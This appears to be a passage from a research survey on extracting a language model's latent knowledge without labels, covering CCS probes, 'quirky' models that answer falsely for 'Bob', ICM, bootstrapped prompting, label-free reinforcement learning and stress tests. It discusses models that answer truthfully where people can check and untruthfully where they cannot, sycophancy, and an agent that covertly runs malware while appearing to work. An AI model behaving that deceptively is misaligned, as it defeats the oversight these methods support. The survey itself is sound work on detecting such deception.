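The method clearly helps against random words, where the usual normalization left both methods close to chance. Laurito and colleagues used the usual normalization on the test questions, so the improved probes also work on activations that haven't gone through the clustering step. But they still score 13 to 17 points below the supervised probe.

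The results for Alice are harder to interpret. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes predicted her opinion, but most probes still did no better than chance on the reviews. Probes on other models predicted her opinion more often, though less often than in the original experiments. When the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier failure on any of three models, and CCS was accurate with either normalization. How much a character's opinion misleads CCS may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

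Cluster normalization barely changed the effect of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues explain that the wording of those prompts changes the knowledge the model represents, and doesn't add a distracting feature that could be removed. They acknowledge that their method can't separate a model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge. This is because features with opposite values for the two halves of a pair cancel out of the average, as truth does. If a model represents whether a human would accept a statement, that feature also cancels out, so the clustering can't detect it.

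### Quirky models

The models that answer differently for Alice and Bob provide a more direct test, because each contains two competing sets of answers and the researchers know which is correct. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* covers 96 of them, one for each combination of twelve tasks and eight base models, which have between 410 million and 12 billion weights.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained probes only on easy questions in prompts that named Alice, then tested them on hard questions in prompts that named Bob. This imitates a model that is truthful where people can check it and untruthful where they can't. They measured success by the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

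gap recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. Recovering 100% means finding the truth in Bob's prompts about as well as in Alice's, and recovering 0% means doing no better than the probe trained to predict Bob's answers.

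| Probe | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on everything, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The first two columns are encouraging for probes in general. The best probe recovered three quarters of the gap, even with supervision limited to easy questions and a truthful character. Average recovery across all the methods also increased with the capability of the base model.

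The last column is a serious problem for Burns's argument. The supposed advantage of a label-free method is that researchers can train it directly on questions they can't answer. When the researchers did this here, CCS lost most of its accuracy. It did better when they trained it only on prompts where they already knew the model was truthful. That choice of prompts provides information about which set of answers is correct, much as labels would. The researchers also used labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true". They concluded that CCS and PCA don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

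The researchers did find one advantage to CCS. If it worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too, and it rarely switched to following Bob. Supervised probes were less predictable, especially in later layers, where they sometimes followed the model's output. This fits the commenter's suggestion that a model first forms a general view and later adjusts it to the speaker. To avoid the problem, the researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing reached at least 95% of its maximum. They think a supervised probe with the same tendency as CCS might combine the strengths of both.

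Prompt wording again made a large difference. With Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when all the prompts had the same format, but nothing when the researchers mixed at least ten styles. It recovered 52% when they put the mixed prompts into a standard frame that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" PCA trained on everything recovered 67% with the standard frame and 35% with the single format. The best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83% with mixed styles, but fell to 65% with the standard frame.

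The researchers also tested an anomaly detector. They recorded a probe's outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from the usual pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUC of 0.95. Like the cautious rule, this method can warn that an answer may be unreliable, but it can't identify the right answer. It may also raise false alarms, since a truthful answer to an unusually hard question may depart from a pattern based only on easy ones.

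However, these models are easier to deal with than the case that worried Burns. Bob's answers differ from Alice's on many questions that people can check, so the data for training a probe on Alice includes plenty of evidence against Bob's answers. The researchers acknowledge that a model might instead always use a process that doesn't track truth but goes wrong only where nobody can supervise it. A human simulator would behave this way.

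A long conversation may also change more of what a model computes than a single name in the prompt does. That could explain why the truth direction Lampinen and colleagues studied in 2026 reversed during some conversations, while the correct answer could usually still be read from the quirky models.

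## Newer label-free methods and how they perform in harder tests

CCS and similar methods search a model's activations for a direction that represents truth. A newer group of methods uses the model's outputs instead. The model judges many claims, and its judgements on some help it judge others. Researchers use the term "unsupervised elicitation" for any method that gets answers out of a model without labels, whether by probe, prompt or fine-tuning.

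### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM looks for a set of "True" and "False" verdicts on many claims such that the model can predict each verdict from all the others and no two verdicts contradict each other.

ICM uses a pretrained model, meaning one that developers have trained only to predict text. Each prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and ends with "I think this claim is". The model then assigns probabilities to "True" and "False" as the next word. If the prompt starts with other claims and their verdicts, the model tends to continue whatever pattern those verdicts follow. The score for a whole set of verdicts is

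U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims and their verdicts) − I

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its verdict, I counts contradictions, and α sets how much predictability matters relative to consistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
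4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite verdicts, as do claims 3 and 4, so only four of the 16 possible sets of verdicts remain. One has approving verdicts on honesty and hacking tests, and another has them on lying and correct code. Both score badly because a model given one half of either set will predict the opposite verdicts for the other half. Of the remaining two, the set with approving verdicts on honesty and correct code scores higher because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The CCS loss, by contrast, stays the same when true and false are swapped.

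With thousands of claims there are far too many sets to compare, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random verdicts.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a verdict, and give it the verdict that the model finds likelier in view of all the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing verdict, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
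4. Keep the change if the score goes up. If the score goes down by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Under this rule, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and a 2% chance after a thousand steps. The search can escape a bad start but becomes more selective later. When it ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the verdicts or put them in a prompt as worked examples.

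The repair in step 3 probably does more to prevent contradictions than the penalty in the score. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and their formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so raising the probability of a single verdict from 0.865 to 0.90 is enough to offset the penalty for one contradiction. They found that maximizing the score without repairs left many contradictions.

### How well ICM did

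Wen and colleagues tested ICM on worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, on answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and on Alpaca, where the task is to say which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics and the 70B version for the rest, with 2,048 to 2,560 training claims per task. A fourth task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracies in percent, including those for training on verdicts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model.

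| Task | Human-supplied labels | GPT-4o's verdicts | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM comes within about a point of correct labels on three tasks. On Alpaca it beats the human labels, but each human label came from one annotator, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people.

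The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the consistency check used the correct answers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that the check forces the model to give two answers to the same question the same label if their correct labels match. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all correctly labeled "false". Once the model labels London "false" because it is a capital, the check makes it label the other three "false" too. But Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately lower without any consistency check, so this leak of the correct labels probably doesn't account for most of the result.

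ICM's lead over CCS may come more from fine-tuning and the use of the model's outputs than from a better criterion for truth. Wen and colleagues gave CCS its best layer and the more accurate of its two possible assignments of true and false, but it was still only a linear probe, whereas they fine-tuned the whole model on ICM's labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability, it performed about as well as CCS.

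The blog task comes closest to a superhuman question. Five annotators averaged 60% on the test pairs, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on the genders the bloggers stated themselves. So ICM isn't limited to what annotators can do. But Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by asking the same model directly, ten points more than Wen and colleagues got that way, and ICM improves on that by only about five points. The task may also lack the kind of competing answer that worried Burns, since people who are right only 60% of the time probably don't share a firm wrong belief that the model could pick up.

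ICM has also worked in something close to commercial training. Wen and colleagues used it to judge 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Since a prompt can't hold thousands of long replies, they split the data into parts and fine-tuned the model on all but one part before it judged the remaining part. They used the judgements to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to get high scores from it. On average, this assistant did as well as one based on human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus graded the assistants, so the comparison isn't independent of human judgement if human labels also shaped that model.

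The evidence on scale is mixed. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of correct labels with Llama 8B and came close to them with the 70B version. ICM's reward models, trained on 5,000 pairs, improved from 69% accuracy with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. But reward models trained on human labels improved more, from slightly worse than ICM's with Haiku to better with Sonnet. Wen and colleagues expect this to reverse once models are broadly superhuman at these tasks, but these experiments could not confirm that.

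### What ICM can't find

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model.

That is harmless for poems about the sun, but it matters if truth on some subject is less salient than popular opinion. Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar and colleagues' criticism that many features satisfy logical consistency, and say that mutual predictability addresses it. Mutual predictability does rule out the arbitrary mixtures of right and wrong answers that CCS allows, but it doesn't rule out a consistent but mistaken worldview. Given a hundred verdicts from someone who believes popular myths, a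 model can predict the next one just as well as it could for an expert.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this concern. They added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models did substantially better with ICM's labels. Random errors disrupt the pattern in the labels, whereas ICM's errors presumably follow the model's own understanding of the task. This helps on ordinary benchmarks, but it also makes ICM's mistakes likely to be systematic and consistent with the model's other judgments.

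### Bootstrapped prompting

Far simpler methods can achieve much of ICM's success. Shrivastava and colleagues tested ICM's components separately on the same datasets. They began with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question, using randomly labelled examples. This alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompts full of correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of correctly labelled examples.

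Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, but the examples still show the model what the task is and that it should answer "True" or "False", which could explain the gain. The original prompts also ended with a space, which tends to make Llama models predict a number, so zero-shot prompting may have looked worse than it should.

The most useful component was bootstrapping, which feeds the model's own answers back to it:

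1. Ask the model about some claims without examples.
2. Put eight of these claims before each new claim, four with the answer "True" and four with "False".
3. Use the answers from this second round as examples in a longer prompt, with up to 128 of them.

Adding a consistency check between rounds closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on the resulting answers closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with correct labels, even without the check that leaks answers. This is some evidence that, on well-known misconceptions, the pattern a large model settles into matches the truth rather than the myth.

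Bootstrapping also takes less computation than ICM. Each step of ICM recalculates the probability of every verdict so far, so the computation grows with the square of the number of claims. ICM took hours to label 256 claims with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's published results with its official code, though one of Wen's co-authors had independently reproduced them on another model. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the verdicts rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 claims. On the blog task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have given higher accuracy, but a researcher without labels can't identify the peak.

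More data didn't help the simple methods either. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 claims to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels gained roughly 10 points. Models trained on their own answers mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Generating the answers once, instead of updating them during training, prevented the drop but brought no gain. A model's own answers only bring out what it already has, while a large set of correct labels can teach it something new. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge, because the techniques may fail when a human belief is consistent, salient and wrong.

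### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why a model can improve by making its answers agree. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where each answer's probability depends on the answers before it. By the rules of probability, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. A standard result in data compression says that −χ, rounded up, is the number of bits needed to write the set down in a code based on the model. The most coherent answers are therefore the ones with the shortest description.

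In their example, a model expects 30% of people to put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard and "other" are each more popular on burgers, at 35%, but each of those groups splits evenly between ketchup and something else on their fries. Mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits to describe, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Choosing the two answers together therefore gives mayonnaise on both, even though it isn't the most popular choice for either food.

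According to Qiu and colleagues, debate, in which two copies of a model revise opposing arguments in turn, fits this theory exactly. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. This difference matters when there are two competing worldviews. Suppose a model expects 70% of texts on a subject to repeat popular opinion and 30% to follow the experts, and that each kind of author is perfectly predictable. The full set of popular answers then takes 0.5 bits to describe and the full set of expert answers takes 1.7, however many questions there are. Coherence would favour popular opinion because it is more common in the training text. ICM would score both sets about equally, because the other answers are enough to identify the kind of author, which makes the probability of each answer close to 1.

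The theory does come with a guarantee. If the correct answers take L bits to describe, and researchers have labels for N questions, then with probability 1 − δ the best trade-off between fitting the labels and staying coherent has

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

With L = 100 and δ = 0.05, this guarantees 80% accuracy with 10,000 labels but only 36% with 1,000. L is small when a model predicts the correct answers well, so Qiu and colleagues recommend pretrained models. But the labelled questions must be a random sample of the questions that researchers want answered, and no such sample exists for superhuman questions. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that maximizing coherence alone does as well as adding labels, and they warn that accuracy can fall without limit if the new questions have nothing in common with the labelled ones.

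They also reply to the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. A pretrained model has learned a lot about the world, so a theory that contradicts its training text gets a low score, and better reasoning should expose contradictions that are harder to find. They admit that this may not be enough to single out one set of beliefs. The reply is weakest for errors shared by most people who wrote the training text, because little of that text contradicts them.

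Their experiments are small. In one, a model with 0.6 billion weights compared honest solutions to hard mathematics problems with deliberately misleading ones by OpenAI's GPT-5. The misleading solutions seemed more plausible when judged one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when the small model measured how well solutions to related problems fitted together. This is encouraging because the small model was far too weak to follow the mathematics, but GPT-5 wrote misleading solutions only because it was prompted to.

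### Reinforcement learning without labels

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a problem many times and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward normally depends on whether an attempt matches a known answer. Label-free versions instead reward attempts that agree with the majority of the model's other attempts, or that the model is confident about.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) find that all such rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. If a model gives one answer in 60% of its attempts and another in 40%, rewarding the majority answer pushes the first towards 100%. Accuracy on that problem rises towards 100% if the first answer is right, but falls from 40% towards zero if the second is right. The method therefore depends on the model's initial confidence matching correctness, which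 nobody can check on questions beyond human ability.

In their experiments, every method based on the model's own signals improved at first and then collapsed. The model's initial preferences affected when the collapse happened more than the training settings did. Training on small, specialized datasets was an exception and did not collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

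Sharpening each problem separately should make accuracy level off rather than collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to links between problems. Training on one problem changes the answers to others, and a shift shared by many problems can reinforce itself. The risk grows with the size of the training set and with how undecided the model is at the start, so collapse may be more likely when the method is scaled up on hard questions. Removing the shared shift can prevent this form of collapse, but inside a network the instability may move to another shared pattern and reduce accuracy.

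He and colleagues got steadier improvement from rewards that come from outside the model's own preferences, particularly with problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Their evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that label-free training will go further in areas like mathematics, where a program can check answers, than on questions such as whether an untested compound is toxic.

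### Three harder tests

Most of these results come from convenient datasets, in which truth is the most salient feature, true and false claims are about equally common, and every claim has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues, a group connected with Anthropic that includes several developers of bootstrapped prompting, built datasets that lack each of these properties. They tested bootstrapped prompting, CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe, which is trained with labels on easy questions (here, comparisons of numbers) in the hope that it works on hard ones. They did not test ICM itself.

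Some of their results are values of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the AUC used earlier. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the method ranks the true claim above the false one in three out of four pairs. AUROC measures only the ranking, so even a method with a perfect 1.0 may not give a researcher the cutoff score that separates true claims from false ones.

#### Features more salient than truth

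The first test showed Llama 3.1 8B a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Agreeing with such a remark is a form of sycophancy. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy most because it was the most salient change. Cluster normalization, which had helped against random words in earlier experiments, made no appreciable difference in this test.

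The professor is an artificial addition, like the distractors Farquhar and colleagues used in 2023. A second dataset, LIAR, needs no added distractor because it contains real political statements that are both rated by fact-checkers and labeled left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers followed political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than correctness. The pattern was similar for comments on news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

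This is probably the most direct evidence that a label-free method won't necessarily find truth just because the prompt asks about it. But the model tested has 8 billion weights, and a larger one may represent factual correctness more prominently.

#### Training data with few false claims

In theory, the normalization step in CCS removes the truth feature if all the claims have the same answer. An experiment only partly confirmed this. CCS and PCA did much worse when every GSM8K solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced, but when every solution was wrong, they did as well as on the balanced set or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

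Canavan and colleagues also tested a task that resembles a real use of such methods. Llama had to recognize malicious sequences of ten shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. In the malicious sequences, an AI agent downloads and runs dummy malware while appearing to do its job. In practice, nearly all training examples would be harmless, so the researchers used training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were harmless.

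With these sets, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, and the balance of the training set can't affect it because it never uses that set. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. It is remarkable that a probe trained on comparisons of numbers can recognize malware at all. Its improvement with model size is what we would expect from Burns's argument, but the probe uses labels.

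The data may also contain a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could separate some of the sequences by style.

#### Questions without an answer

A useful method should also indicate when the model doesn't know. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used Llama 3.1 70B. The mathematical claims should get scores near the extremes and the political ones scores in the middle. They measured this with

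relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G stands for the scores on mathematics and X for an equal mixture of the scores on both. Suppose the mathematical scores are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers. If the political scores are all 0, relative confidence is 100%. If they are also 1 or −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting classified the mathematics well but was just as confident about politics. CCS instead separated the claims by source dataset. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this error is partly due to the artificial mixture. The result still weakens Burns's proposal to recognize a superhuman model's belief by its confidence on questions where people have no opinion, because a method that is confident about everything would pass that test without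 detecting any knowledge.

### What ensembles and combined methods gained

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better in two ways. The first was to combine approaches, using the unlabelled data to find concepts that are salient in the hard task and the easy labels to rule out the irrelevant ones. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss plus an ordinary supervised loss on the easy questions.

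The second hope was that at least one of many salient features would be truth. An ensemble adds up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. The consensus version reverses a probe's sign if it disagrees with the probes already added on more than half of the claims. The other version weights each probe by how well it does on the easy questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those questions counts about 55 times as much as one with an AUROC of 0.5.

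The newer methods improved results, but not reliably. Ensembles of PCA components were the only methods that didn't follow political leaning on LIAR, but one of them, weighted by the easy questions, did poorly on mathematics in the test with unanswerable questions. When most of the shell commands were safe, none of the combined methods or ensembles scored above 0.75, so on the 70B model they did worse than the easy-to-hard probe alone. Adding unlabelled data can evidently make a method worse if the data is unbalanced. Consensus has a more basic weakness, because it will track politics if most of the components do.

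### Failures that nobody notices

Researchers can detect all these failures only because the datasets have labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody would have a list of those undetected crimes to check the method against, so if it tracked something other than illegality, the error could stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

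A method's own measure of success may not reveal that it has failed. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reached a very low loss while doing little better than chance. In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds of making its answers more coherent, but the best round of each run averaged 46%, and choosing that round requires labels. Canavan and colleagues also used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true" and which layer to read, so even their discouraging figures may be higher than a researcher would get on a superhuman task.

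Testing on ordinary questions first, as Christiano suggested, catches methods that fail everywhere but misses those that fail only when there are salient errors, unbalanced data or unanswerable questions. Canavan and colleagues recommend building these difficulties into the tests, but warn that a real task may have others that nobody foresaw. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would apply the smallest fix that passes the latest benchmark. Someone replied that a technique would be worth using if it solved 90% of the problem across many realistic stress tests, including some built by other people, without exploiting differences between the tests and reality.

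### Questions that somebody settles later

A reader of Burns's post had suggested testing a probe on scientific claims that are likely to be settled soon. The blog task is similar in that the annotators couldn't work out the answers, but the authors had recorded them.

Researchers could run such a test in mathematics without the wait, by taking a model whose training text ends before October 2026 and asking it about the problems in OpenAI's release of that month. By Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's count, about 156 of these have a complete certificate in Lean. The researchers would need to rewrite half of the theorems as their negations, so that "true" and "false" were equally common. With 156 questions, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from guessing.

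Distinguishing what the model knows from expert opinion would be harder. Mathematicians often have a firm view about an unproved conjecture, usually that it is true, and a model may have learned that view from their papers. Only cases where most experts turned out to be wrong are informative, and the 156 theorems may include very few of them. The wording could also reveal the answer, since a theorem tends to look more natural than its negation.

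A low score could also mean that the model didn't know the answers. Researchers could partly check this by giving the model time to attempt a proof. If it succeeds, it can work out the answer, though it may not do so when it only reads the statement.

Questions about future events are easier to collect in large numbers, and people can record their own forecasts in advance for comparison. But the result of an election or a drug trial may not follow from anything a model could know beforehand, so even a perfect method could still make mistakes. The test would also cover only questions that people eventually settle, which may be easier than the ones where they would most need the model.
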